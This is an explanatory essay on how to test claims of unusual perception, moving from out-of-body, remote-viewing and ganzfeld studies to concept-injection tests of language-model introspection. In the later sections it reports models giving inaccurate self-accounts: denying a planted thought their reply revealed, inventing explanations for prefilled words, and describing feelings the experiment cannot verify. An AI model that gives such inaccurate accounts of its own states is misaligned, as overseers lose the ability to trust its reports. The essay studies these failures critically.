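Testing practised volunteers avoids most of the losses that hospital studies face. In a trial published in the journal *Explore* in 2026, the neuroscientist Marina Weiler and three colleagues worked with 21 people in Brazil who considered themselves experienced at leaving their bodies. *Experiment Tested Out-of-Body Experiences. Two Reported Seeing Things Scientists Can't Explain* (Starr, 2026) describes a set-up with three rooms. The participant rested on a bed or in an armchair in one room for 60 to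 90 minutes, while the researchers waited in a second room with the door closed. A laptop in a third room, seven metres down a hallway, faced the wall and displayed one picture from a pool of 100.

A researcher started the program that chose the picture, turned the laptop around and left before anything appeared on the screen. Nobody learned which picture it was until the analysis months later, so no experimenter could drop a hint about it. This also addresses the objection that believers raised against Tart. To cheat, a participant would have had to leave the room, walk down the hall and look behind the screen.

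Ten participants reported an out-of-body experience, according to Barney (2026), in *Trial Testing Out-of-Body Experiences Produces Unexpected Twist*, a statement from Weiler's university. Thirteen participants described the target. Eight of them, well under half of all participants, had felt that they were out of their bodies, and the other five spoke of something like an inner screen.

The researchers used AI to rank all 100 pictures by how well they fitted each description. The correct picture ranked between 16th and 92nd, and overall accuracy was no better than guessing. Even a first place could have been luck, because with 13 descriptions and 100 pictures, chance would put the correct picture first at least once in about one such study in eight.

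The participants clearly failed to identify the target, even though they had practised and were tested in conditions that gave them some comfort. The result is only weak evidence against a rare ability, because just eight people gave a description from an out-of-body experience. Weiler and her colleagues suggest that a more memorable or emotionally engaging target might have worked better.

### Matches that nobody planned for

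The trial became news because of what two participants said about the researchers' room. Participant 7 described one researcher on the left looking at a computer and another farther back reading a book. Participant 13 described one researcher on the right taking notes and another on the left at the computer. Both descriptions matched the trial records, and Starr reports that the researchers were not sitting in their usual places in either session. The organisers say the participants could not have seen them.

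Barney states that these observations cannot count as evidence for out-of-body experiences, because they were not among the outcomes the researchers had defined in advance. Without a definition fixed in advance, nobody can work out how surprising the matches are.

For the laptop, a guess had a 1 in 100 chance of putting the right picture first, because the researchers had fixed the pool. A remark about the other room has no known chance of being right by luck. Suppose each of the 21 participants made one remark about something out of sight, and each remark had a 1 in 10 chance of fitting the facts well enough to impress someone. Two or more impressive matches would then occur by luck in about 64% of such trials. If the chance per remark were 1 in 100, they would occur in just under 2%. Whether two matches are surprising depends almost entirely on the chance per remark, and nobody can estimate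 that fairly after hearing which remarks came true. Two researchers spending an hour or more in a room will often be using a computer, reading or taking notes. A wrong remark about them, or a correct one about the weather, would probably have received little attention or a different headline.

Ordinary ways of learning a fact are also harder to rule out when nobody set out to hide it. Weiler and her colleagues carefully isolated the laptop, but they had no reason to keep their seating secret, and at least the researchers themselves knew where they had sat. The same problem applies to Monroe's visitor. Tart had guarded a number on a shelf, but nobody had thought to prevent Monroe from overhearing a cough that could reveal the visitor's presence.

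AWARE produced a similar case. One of the two patients who recalled their resuscitation, a 57-year-old man, said he had looked down from a corner of the room and seen a bald, heavily built man in blue scrubs and a blue hat. He also remembered an automated voice saying "shock the patient". Medical records supported his account, including the use of a defibrillator. Parnia and colleagues treat this as a verified period of awareness, possibly lasting three minutes, when they would not have expected his brain to be working. He may well have been aware, but he could have heard the machine in the ordinary way. He also said that the man in blue had visited him the next day, so he could have learned what the man looked like before the interview.

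An unplanned match is still a useful source of ideas. After the Brazilian trial, the researchers proposed that someone in the closed room could wear a distinctive piece of clothing, which future participants might notice. To make this a test, they would have to draw the item at random from a fixed list, photograph it, and ask every participant about it. The wearer would know the answer, so someone else would have to conduct the interview, and participants would have to give their final answers before meeting the wearer. With ten possible hat colours and 21 participants, guessing would produce about two correct answers on average, and seven or more in about one trial in 300.

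## Scoring free descriptions without rewarding lucky guesses

A hat colour or a five-digit number is either right or wrong, but a description such as "something tall, near water, with people about" fits many places, so someone has to judge how well it fits the target. This problem came up constantly in remote viewing, the attempt to describe a distant place without using the senses. The physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff made remote viewing famous in the 1970s at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California.

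*Remote Viewing Revisited* (Marks, 1982) describes a typical session. One person drives to a park, a church or a railway station. At an agreed time, a second person at the laboratory tries to describe or draw the place while an experimenter asks questions. The traveller returns and takes the describer to see the site, and everyone is usually delighted. Marks, a psychologist and one of the method's main critics, found the experience compelling and occasionally eerie when he tried it. But someone standing in front of a fountain will notice the phrases that fit a fountain and overlook the rest.

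### Blind judging

Researchers deal with this by making the description compete. A simple version with four pictures works as follows.

1. A random draw picks one of the four as the target.
2. The participant gives a description, and the experimenter records it.
3. Someone removes anything from the record, such as a date, that could identify the target by other means.
4. A judge who does not know the target sees the description and all four pictures in shuffled order, and ranks the pictures from 1 (best fit) to 4 (worst).
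5. The experimenter looks up the rank the judge gave to the target.

The judge can be as lenient as they like in matching a description to the target, because they judge the decoys just as leniently. A vague description gains no advantage, since it fits the decoys as well as the target.

Suppose an experimenter runs 20 sessions, with a new draw and a new set of pictures each time, and gets these results:

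| Rank given to the target | Sessions | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |

One way to score this is to count first places. Eight or more would occur by luck in about 10% of such experiments, so the result is unremarkable. Another is to add up the ranks, which gives 8 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 40. Chance would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and a total of 40 or less would occur in only about 3% of experiments. Both methods are legitimate, but the experimenter has to pick one before seeing the results.

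At SRI, the judge received a whole series of transcripts and a list of the sites, visited each site, and ranked the transcripts there. This method needs no separate decoys, because each transcript serves as a decoy for the others. But a remark in one transcript about an earlier session can help the judge match both transcripts to their sites.

### Clues in the SRI transcripts

Targ and Puthoff published their first results in *Nature* in 1974. Pat Price, a former police commissioner, had described nine places within half an hour's drive of the laboratory. Five SRI scientists from outside the project matched the descriptions to the places, and their majority vote was right for six of the nine. Random matching would get one right on average, and six or more about once in 1,800 attempts. In 1976, Puthoff and Targ published *A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances*,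 which reported more than fifty experiments with several people.

Marks and Kammann (1978), in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*, ran duplicate experiments that did not confirm these claims. Their judges could not match the transcripts to the places. Marks and Kammann suspected that SRI's judges had received extra help, but Targ and Puthoff refused to release their transcripts. Arthur Hastings, who had helped Tart check the clock casing in Miss Z's room, was SRI's main judge. He lent Marks the nine Price transcripts and showed him six of the nine from a second series, with Hella Hammid.

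Marks found 24 clues in those six Hammid transcripts. Four of the six carried dates. In one, Hammid complained that the traveller's parting words, "I'll see you in church", had clouded her mind. In another, she mentioned a pumpkin field she had already visited. In a Price transcript, Targ encouraged him with "Nothing like having 3 successes behind you", which shows it was the fourth session.

Knowing the order of the sessions helps only a judge who also knows the order of the targets. For the Price series, Hastings had a list of the targets in the order the experimenters used them. Puthoff denied this in a letter in 1978, then conceded it in 1980 and called it an inadvertent error. For the Hammid series, Hastings received three lists: one in random order, one close to the true order, and a map whose labels also gave hints.

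To test how much the clues helped, Marks gave them to three people in New Zealand, along with the lists and the map. These judges had none of Hammid's descriptions and could not visit the sites. One assigned the "church" transcript to the Methodist church and the other transcript from that day to the merry-go-round. The remark about pumpkins settled which pair of sites had come earlier on another day. If a judge ranks six transcripts at random at each of six sites, the ranks of the correct ones add up to 21 on average. Hastings's ranks added up to 9, and the New Zealand judges' to 10, 8 and 8.

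Hastings may have matched the transcripts by their descriptions, as he was supposed to, without using the clues. But someone with only the clues could have done just as well, so his score is not evidence that the descriptions were accurate. Marks also makes the stronger claim that nobody could match the transcripts without the clues, but that claim needed a separate test.

*Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments* (Puthoff, Targ and Tart, 1979), a defence submitted to *Nature*, included a reanalysis in which Tart had one series judged again after an effort to remove the clues. The result was still above chance. This was the right test, but outsiders could not check it until SRI released the transcripts in July 1985. In 1986, Marks and Christopher Scott reported that the transcripts still contained clues, so Tart's result had the same weakness as the one it was meant to defend.

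### The 1995 government review

The US government spent about $20 million on remote viewing over two decades, hoping to use it for spying. In 1995, at Congress's request, the CIA commissioned the American Institutes for Research to evaluate the programme. The institutes asked for reports from Jessica Utts, a statistician who thought the evidence was good, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist who had criticised parapsychology for years.

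Utts concluded that there was a statistically significant effect, with some people scoring 5% to 15% above chance. Her argument did not depend on the early SRI work, because the programme later moved to a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), whose experiments had better controls and still gave positive results.

Hyman accepted that the scores appeared to be above chance, but not that they established extrasensory perception. Parapsychologists identify it only by eliminating ordinary explanations, so an unnoticed flaw looks like a success. He wanted independent laboratories to repeat the results first. Critics also objected that the judge in the SAIC experiments was the programme's principal investigator. In *Experiment One of the SAIC Remote Viewing Program*, Wiseman and Milton re-examined a key study, in which the evaluators had found no discernible flaws, for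 four possible problems. Wiseman later argued that its participants had had several opportunities to pick up cues.

Utts's calculations are good evidence that the scores were not just luck, but they don't resolve Hyman's objection, which was about what caused the scores. Whether remote viewing was useful was easier to settle. The institutes found that it had never produced usable intelligence, and the CIA closed the programme. This doesn't rule out a small effect, since an ability to beat chance by a few per cent could be real and still useless to a spy.

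### Popular guesses

Some answers come up often whatever the target is. Suppose 20 people have one session each and choose from the same four pictures. Half choose the beach, and the rest are spread evenly over the other three. If the beach is the target in five sessions, they will get five right on average, which is the chance score. If it happens to be the target in ten, they will average 6.7. Researchers can get a fair baseline by keeping everyone's answers fixed, reshuffling the list of targets thousands of times, and counting how often a shuffled list gives at least as many correct answers as the real one. Language models have favourite answers too, so tests of their reports need a similar correction.

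In a 1976 study, people at computer terminals across North America tried to describe a mineral sample from a set of ten. Judges matched 8 of the 33 descriptions to the correct sample, when chance would give 3.3. Five of the eight were for opals or salt, which were the targets in ten sessions. But people tended to describe opals and salt even when the target was something else. In the 23 sessions with other targets, eight descriptions fitted one of those two best.

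Marks compares the two rates, 50% and 35%, and concludes that little is left to explain. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a correct match had to be the right mineral of the two, while either counted in the other sessions. His comparison of ranks is more convincing. Opals and salt had an average rank of 2.80 when they were the target and 2.96 when they were not, so the descriptions contained almost no information about which mineral was on the table.

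A simple precaution is to use each type of target equally often. *Follow‐up on the U.S. Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) remote viewing experiments* (2023) dropped judges because their verdicts were too unstable. It used 32 locations, eight each of military bases, hospitals, schools and cemeteries. Someone who answered "hospital" every time would get eight right, the score expected by chance.

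### Many guesses at one target

In another experiment from 1976, Hastings and David Hurt had 36 people try to describe the same place. A throw of a die had selected it from six sites, and Hurt drove there with a companion. Hastings then named and described all six sites to the group, and 20 of the 36 picked the right one, a playground.

The die was thrown only once, so the 36 answers were not independent trials. If they had been, chance would have given six correct answers on average, and 20 or more would have occurred about once in 8 million experiments. But suppose that 20 people would have picked the playground whatever the die showed, because it was the most appealing of the six or because Hastings described it more vividly. The chance that the die would land on the group's favourite was one in six.

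Parapsychologists call this mistake the stacking effect. The result looks strong because many people took part, but they were all guessing at the same target. To avoid this, an experimenter can draw a new target for each person or count the whole group as one trial. A study by Whitson and colleagues, also from 1976, shows why this matters. Drawings by 27 art students favoured the target, a bicycle tunnel. When the experimenters repeated the test with 14 other students and a new target, the drawings favoured a site that was not the target.

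### Choosing what to count and when to stop

An experimenter can also get a good score by deciding what counts after seeing the results, such as whether to use first places or rank sums. The report on the minerals gave results for only six of the 12 participants. Brenda Dunne and John Bisaha asked people to describe places before anyone had selected them, and picked ten targets but reported on seven. They also seem to have taken several photographs at each site and given the judges only one. If the person who chose the photograph had read the description, they could have picked the view that matched it best, and blind judging afterwards would not correct this.

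Stopping at a convenient moment has a similar effect. Suppose people guess whether a picture is on the left or the right, and each person quits if the first guess is right but otherwise makes one more. Half of them finish with a score of 100%, a quarter with 50% and a quarter with zero. The average personal score is 62.5%, even though everyone is guessing. Pooling all the guesses removes the bias, because half of them are right on average. Experimenters can also mislead themselves by stopping the whole study when the results look good. If they check for significance at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points, and stop at the first significant result, they will report an effect about 14% of the time when there is none.

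### Tighter rules for the ganzfeld

These problems led a critic and a believer to an unusual agreement about the ganzfeld experiment. *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a 2024 review of the method, describes the usual procedure. A participant reclines under red light with halved ping-pong balls over their eyes while headphones play a steady noise. For 15 to 30 minutes, the participant says aloud whatever comes to mind. Meanwhile, a "sender" in another room typically looks at a picture or video clip. The participant then tries to pick out the sender's picture or clip from a set of four, so a random guess has a 25% chance of being right.

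Hyman examined the 42 ganzfeld experiments from 1974 to 1982 and found faults in every one. More than half failed to guard against leakage. Only 36% used duplicate pictures for the final choice, and in the others the participant might have noticed which picture the sender had handled. Charles Honorton, who had pioneered the method, disputed how much the faults mattered but came to agree that these studies could not establish extrasensory perception. In 1986 the two jointly published stricter standards, including automatic control by computer, and called for new studies before anyone drew a final conclusion.

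Honorton's computer-controlled series met most of the standards. Participants chose correctly in 32% of 329 sessions, a result that chance would produce in well under 1% of such series. But Hyman noticed that people beat chance only on video clips, not on still pictures. The hit rate was 25% for clips that had been the target only once and 52% for those used six or more times. This could be because tapes that had been played often looked more worn than the decoys, or because clips that people tended to choose anyway happened to come up often as targets.

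Later reviews disagree. Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman combined 30 newer studies in 1999 and found no significant effect. In 2010 Lance Storm and colleagues combined 29 studies and reported 483 hits in 1,498 trials, or 32.2%, but critics said the review left out failed replications. *What if consciousness is not an emergent property of the brain?* (2022), which is sympathetic to such claims, counts more than 120 published experiments with about 4,000 trials and a hit rate just over 30%. Luck would almost never produce that rate over so many trials, but combining published studies doesn't remove their flaws, and it leaves out unpublished results.

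Brain-imaging research on extrasensory perception has similar problems. The University of Virginia School of Medicine's *Scientists Mine 70 Years of Research in Search of Answers About ESP* (2026) describes a review of 129 studies, many of which had small samples and inadequate controls. The reviewers thought it premature to draw conclusions.

### The Transparent Psi Project

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting any data. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) combined it with several other safeguards to repeat an experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who had reported in 2011 that people could sense where an erotic picture was about to appear. Twenty-nine experts, 15 who believed in his result and 14 who did not, agreed on the new design.

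Participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, so no judge was needed. The computer chose the side at random only after each guess, so nobody could leak the answer. Because every guess had its own target, the researchers could safely pool guesses from many people. They counted all completed guesses in the erotic trials, including those from people who quit early, so quitting while ahead could not raise the score. The data went straight to a public website. The researchers had fixed five points for analysing the data, and would stop early only if four statistical tests all gave the same result.

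The researchers stopped at the first of these points, after 37,836 guesses by 2,115 people at ten laboratories. The success rate was 49.89%, about 42 fewer correct guesses than half. Bem had reported 53.07% in 1,560 trials. The researchers had calculated that their design would almost certainly detect a true rate of 51%, though it would often miss one of 50.2%.

Some of the safeguards failed. After another audit, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Correction to 'Raising the value of research studies in psychological science'* that an outside site, which was meant to track changes to the software during the study, had not done so, and that the server had overwritten its access logs. At least five sessions had also been restarted against the rules. These faults are very unlikely to have hidden an effect, but the researchers admit that some would have cast doubt on a positive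 result.

The project is strong evidence against an effect of the size Bem reported. It is less informative about remote viewing or the ganzfeld, where people describe what they experience instead of choosing between two curtains.

### Rating cases that had no planted target

Most reports of accurate perception near death come from emergencies in which nobody had hidden a target. Greyson, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The veridical Near-Death Experience Scale*, tried to make judgements about such reports more consistent. Thirteen researchers in the field agreed on eight criteria, including how soon someone investigated, whether a witness confirmed the details, how many details were wrong, and whether the senses or inference could explain what the person reported. Raters give each criterion 1 to 4 points. A total of 27 or more counts as "strong" evidence only if witness confirmation scores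 at least 3.

Eleven human raters and three AI models (versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral) applied the four-level scale to 17 published cases. Their agreement score was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. In 14 of the 17 cases, more than three-quarters of the raters agreed on whether the evidence belonged in the upper or lower half of the scale. But more than 70% chose the same level in only three cases.

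The human raters were all experts in near-death research who had helped to build the scale. Greyson and colleagues included AI models partly to offset any possible bias from this, but the models were not consistently more sceptical. All three rated the case from the AWARE study as strong, as did seven of the 11 people, although the patient could simply have heard the defibrillator.

The scale adds up its criteria, which is part of the problem. A case can total 29, which is rated "strong", with the lowest mark for ruling out ordinary explanations and full marks on the other seven criteria. But leakage can account for an entire report, however promptly someone investigated it and however many witnesses confirmed the details. There is also no chance level to compare the total with, as with the unplanned matches in the Brazilian trial.

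## Planting a known state in a model and asking about it

People who study near-death reports have to work with whatever happened in the emergency room, but a researcher who runs a language model can create the state, choose when it occurs and repeat the trial hundreds of times. The main method, concept injection, adds a pattern that represents a known concept to a model's activations while it runs. The concept is the target, and it appears nowhere in the text the model reads.

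### Turning a word into numbers

Lindsey introduced the best-known version of this test in late 2025. To plant "dust", the procedure goes as follows.

1. Give the model the request "Tell me about dust" and record its activations at one layer, just before it starts to reply.
2. Do the same for 100 other words, such as "desks", "honey" and "justice", and average the recordings.
3. Subtract the average from the recording for "dust". The result is a vector, *v*, which is simply a list of numbers.
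4. Start a new conversation. At the same layer, replace the activations *h* of each token, from a chosen point onwards, with *h*′ = *h* + α*v*. The number α sets the strength of the injection.
5. Ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The activations recorded in step 1 mostly reflect things unrelated to dust, such as the fact that someone has made a request in English and expects a reply. All the recordings share these features, so the subtraction largely removes them.

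A real model uses thousands of numbers per token, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the recording for "dust" is (5, 1, 2) and the average is (2, 1, 3). Then *v* is (3, 0, −1). If a token in the new conversation has the activations (1, 4, 2), an injection at strength 2 changes them to (7, 4, 0). The later layers then use the altered numbers.

Lindsey also made vectors by comparing two texts that differ in one respect. Subtracting the activations for an ordinary text from those for a text in capital letters gave an "all caps" vector. When Lindsey injected this vector into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported noticing something that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

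The experimenter knows a planted state less exactly than a number on a slip of paper. Lindsey knew which word had produced each vector, but a vector may also carry other meanings for the model, and these are hard to identify.

### The injected-thoughts test

Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model replied. The 50 target words included "trumpets", "secrecy" and "bread". Lindsey tried four strengths (1, 2, 4 and 8) at layers spread through each model, with 50 trials for every combination.

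Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A trial was a success only if the model met four conditions:

- It answered that it noticed an injected thought.
- It identified the right concept.
- It reported noticing the thought before it mentioned the word.
- It was coherent, with no garbled text or hallucinations.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best settings (strength 2 and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model). Lindsey also ran sham trials, with the same question but nothing planted. Production models, the versions Anthropic releases for use, gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials. If their false-alarm rate were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be about 5%.

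To succeed by luck, a model would have to claim that it detected a planted state, which it almost never does when none has been planted, and then guess the right word.

The 20% figure is less certain. Ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%, and picking the best of many combinations tends to exaggerate the rate. But Lindsey got 18% in another 50 trials with a slightly different prompt, so the exaggeration is probably small.

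The grading was also looser than the blind judging in the better remote-viewing studies, because the grader, Claude Sonnet 4, was given the word Lindsey had planted. When the word was "secrecy", Claude Opus 4.1 described the thought as "perhaps related to concealment, hiddenness, or privacy". That is a good answer, but a grader that has the planted word might also accept a poor one.

VentureBeat quotes Lindsey calling the experiments "kind of on hard mode", because the model's training had included no such task. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it also had some success with famous people, countries, verbs and everyday objects.

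Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other models, the more capable ones did not reliably do better. Lindsey compared models by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the success rate, because a model that often says yes will sometimes be right. This lowered the scores of some unreleased versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, because they often reported injected thoughts in sham trials. In those trials, one of them most often named "apple" and "elephant".

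Trials without an injection mattered even more for base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up using models that anyone can download, tested the base version of Google's Gemma3-27B. The model reported a detection on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its reports were no evidence that anything had been injected.

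### Too weak and too strong

At low injection strengths, Claude Opus 4.1 usually denied noticing anything. Those injections may have been too weak to detect. But the model also missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others, and Lindsey regards those misses as more genuine failures.

Sometimes the concept affected the reply even though the model denied noticing it. After an injection of "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model's denial was wrong, and a reader would have had a better idea of the target from this reply than the model reported having.

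At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the model's replies, an effect Lindsey calls "brain damage". After an injection of "dust", the model claimed to see "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as if the dust were in front of it. After "vegetables", it replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Stronger injections often produced garbled text. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best, but the right strength varied by concept.

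A researcher who tests only one strength could easily miss a real ability. The researcher can try many strengths without inflating the result by finding a good one with one group of words and then measuring the success rate with another.

### Why the model has to notice before it names

On one trial, Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer. Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote, "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters — wait, that's odd." It went on to identify the injected thought correctly. But the word was already in its output by then, and anyone reading the sentence could have seen that it didn't belong.

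Lindsey counts such replies as failures. If the model says yes before it has written anything related to the concept, it cannot have got the answer by reading its own words.

There is a second reason for the rule. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while pushing its activations towards "love". The model might begin with "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because the injection makes that word likely. The statement would be correct even if nothing in the model had registered the thought before the word came out. Asking whether there is an unexpected thought is a harder test, because pushing the model towards the word "love" does not in itself push it towards the word "yes".

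Lindsey also asked models the easier kind of question, about what they were thinking or what was going on in their minds. Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the planted concept significantly more often than the other models. Lindsey considers these successes less impressive because planting a concept could make a model more likely to talk about it.

These concerns lie behind Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness, which has four criteria:

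- **Accuracy.** The report is veridical.
- **Grounding.** The state it describes has caused it.
- **Internality.** The influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model has registered the fact that it is in the state, and does not merely turn the state into words.

Internality closes one route for leakage. Lindsey's evidence for metacognitive representation is only indirect, and Lindsey acknowledges this as an important limitation.

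The grading rules were also slightly looser than the definition. Claude Sonnet 4 could accept a reply in which the model reported noticing the thought along with the word, and its instructions listed "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the target word as acceptable, though someone who had only felt an urge to say the word might put it that way.

### The study's own controls

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Claude Opus 4.1 a set of 20 questions whose correct answer was no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" and "Are you a human?" The injections did not increase the number of yes answers. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), however, injections into the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised the chance of a yes just as much on unrelated questions as on questions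 about the injection.

Perhaps, instead, the injection makes the model more likely to mention the word, and claiming a detection is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let a model that detected nothing talk about a concept of its choice, so it could mention the word without claiming a detection. Claude Opus 4.1 still reported the injected thought on 18% of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a prompt that rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept. Gemma3-27B and the larger Qwen3-235B still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms.

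A third possibility is that the model notices a disturbance of any kind. Lindsey injected random vectors, which stand for no particular concept. The model detected none until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported an injected thought on only 9 of 100 trials. So disturbance alone can produce some detections, but less effectively than a meaningful vector. Other researchers dispute how much this comparison shows, partly because two vectors of the same size can disturb a model to very different degrees.

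Lindsey also subtracted the concept vectors instead of adding them. At strength 4, the model detected these reversed vectors about as well as the originals. It is unclear what the reverse of "dust" should mean, and the words the model gave in the random and reversed trials, including "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up the words, although it may have detected that something was there.

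A model can detect an injection without correctly naming the injected concept, so it is important to report both rates. At strength 2, Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections but detected and correctly named only 4.6%. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also describes large open models that detected an injection but often named the wrong concept.

The explanation in the prompt seems to help a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model said yes 42% of the time with a concept injected, but only two of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept. A yes to such a vague question means little, especially as the model also said yes 20% of the time with nothing injected.

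### Telling a planted thought from a line of text

The vectors come from a model's activations when it reads a word, so an injection might work like hidden text. The model would behave as if "bread" had been in the prompt. In that case, it would be misreading its input, and its reply would show little about access to internal states.

Lindsey showed models an ordinary sentence, such as "The telescope revealed stunning details of Saturn's rings", and injected an unrelated concept while they read it. In some runs, Lindsey asked the model what word it thought about while reading the sentence. In others, with the same sentence and injection, Lindsey asked it to repeat the sentence. A model succeeded only if it gave a word related to the injected concept in the first case and copied the sentence exactly in the second.

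The scoring here was better. Claude Sonnet 4 picked which of ten candidates was closest to the model's word, without being told which one Lindsey had planted. With ten candidates, guessing would be right 10% of the time. All the models did substantially better than chance on the combined task, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best.

This is good evidence that the injection did not simply overwrite the sentence. It is weaker evidence that the models noticed anything, because they could simply say whatever word the injection made likely. Lindsey does not find the result very surprising, since earlier work had shown that the middle and later layers represent ideas more abstractly than the text itself. The result also seems fragile, because the Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

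### Disowning words it did not choose

Developers can write part of a model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. To ask a model about its intentions, Lindsey showed it a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

Models typically said, correctly, that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the trial but injected the vector for "bread" into the activations for the sentence, before the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often. It sometimes explained why bread had come to mind, and in one case it gave a bizarre explanation and then backed away from it.

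A vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so the content of the injection mattered. The "bread" vector also did not work if Lindsey injected it after the answer, while the model was reading the question about its intention. This suggests that the model used something it had computed before the word appeared, and did not just reread the conversation to check whether "bread" made sense. Injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. The layer that worked best for injected thoughts had no effect here, so the two abilities probably rely on different processes.

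The model's claim that it meant to say "bread" is false, because Lindsey chose the word, but the claim does depend on a planted state that resembles an intention. Ehrsson's volunteers were in a similar position when they felt they were sitting behind themselves. The explanation the model then gives, however, seems to be a plausible story made up to fit the choice, as with the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings.

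Lindsey's last experiment tested whether models could control their internal states, rather than report them. Models copied out a sentence while told to think, or not to think, about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations lined up more closely with the "aquariums" vector after "think about" than after "don't think about", although the second instruction usually left some trace of the word too. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling the model to do it. All the models showed this pattern, but it does not establish that any of them could have said what they were thinking about.

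### What a correct answer leaves unchecked

Successful replies often do more than report a planted concept and name it. In the "all caps" example, Claude Opus 4.1 called the thought "overly intense" and said it stood out unnaturally. In other examples, it claimed to have an emotional reaction. Lindsey's records can confirm only part of what these replies claim.

| Part of the reply | What Lindsey can check it against | Verified? |
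|---|---|---|
| There is an injected thought | The record of which trials had an injection | Yes |
| It concerns loudness or shouting | The text that produced the vector | Yes |
| It feels overly intense | Nothing in the experiment | No |
| It stands out unnaturally | Nothing in the experiment | No |
| It provokes an emotion | Nothing in the experiment | No |

The prompt may have encouraged such details. Lindsey had told the model that someone might put a thought into its mind from outside, and a writer continuing that story would naturally describe the thought as strange or intrusive. When the target was "poetry", the model's reply included "a gentle intrusion or a whisper". The model might have detected the target correctly and based this description on how people write about intrusive thoughts.

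A researcher could test the claim about intensity by varying the injection strength at random, asking the model to rate how intense the thought was, and checking whether the ratings followed the strength. The concept would have to stay the same throughout, since some concepts are easier to detect than others. The claim about emotion is harder to check, because there is no agreed setting that makes an injection more or less emotional for a model.

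This problem is easy to overlook because the verified part makes the rest sound believable. A person who has just seen the model correctly name "algorithms" may also believe its comparison to a light coming on in a dark room full of tools, even though the experiment gives no reason to.

### Repeats on newer models

The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, dates from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on a production model from 2026. The contents pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 list many evaluations, including interviews with Mythos 5 about its circumstances, but no concept-injection test. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

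Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report when asked what it is thinking about. This is encouraging, but reporting such a pattern is a different task from noticing that someone has planted one.

Most of the repeats use open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found moderate detection rates and no false alarms in both Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B with Lindsey's original prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of detection inside a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, even though the model usually denied the injection in its replies. So the effect is not limited to Claude or to one laboratory's equipment.

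Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and became more doubtful, calling the results "fairly messy". Shiller argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models. The question remains open for the strongest models, because outsiders cannot inject anything into them. Shiller concludes that researchers with special access must now show that their models are truly different.

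## Ruling out guesses, clues in the text and general disturbance

Shiller's doubts about open-weight models raise the practical problem that a model can correctly report a planted state in several ordinary ways, each of which needs a different control.

| How a model could be right without access to the planted state | Control |
|---|---|
| It tends to say yes | Sham trials: the same questions with nothing planted |
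| Its visible words give the answer away | A text-only observer: a model that sees the words but not the activations |
| The prompt predicts the answer | A simple classifier that sees only the input |
| It notices that something is wrong, but not what | Impact-matched random perturbations: meaningless changes that disturb the output just as much |

Sham trials are now routine, but Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, knew of no earlier study that combined them with both a text-only observer and impact-matched perturbations.

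### Counting false alarms

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of injection trials on which a model reports an injection. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of sham trials on which it does the same. Psychologists combine them into a measure of how well someone tells the two kinds of trial apart:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

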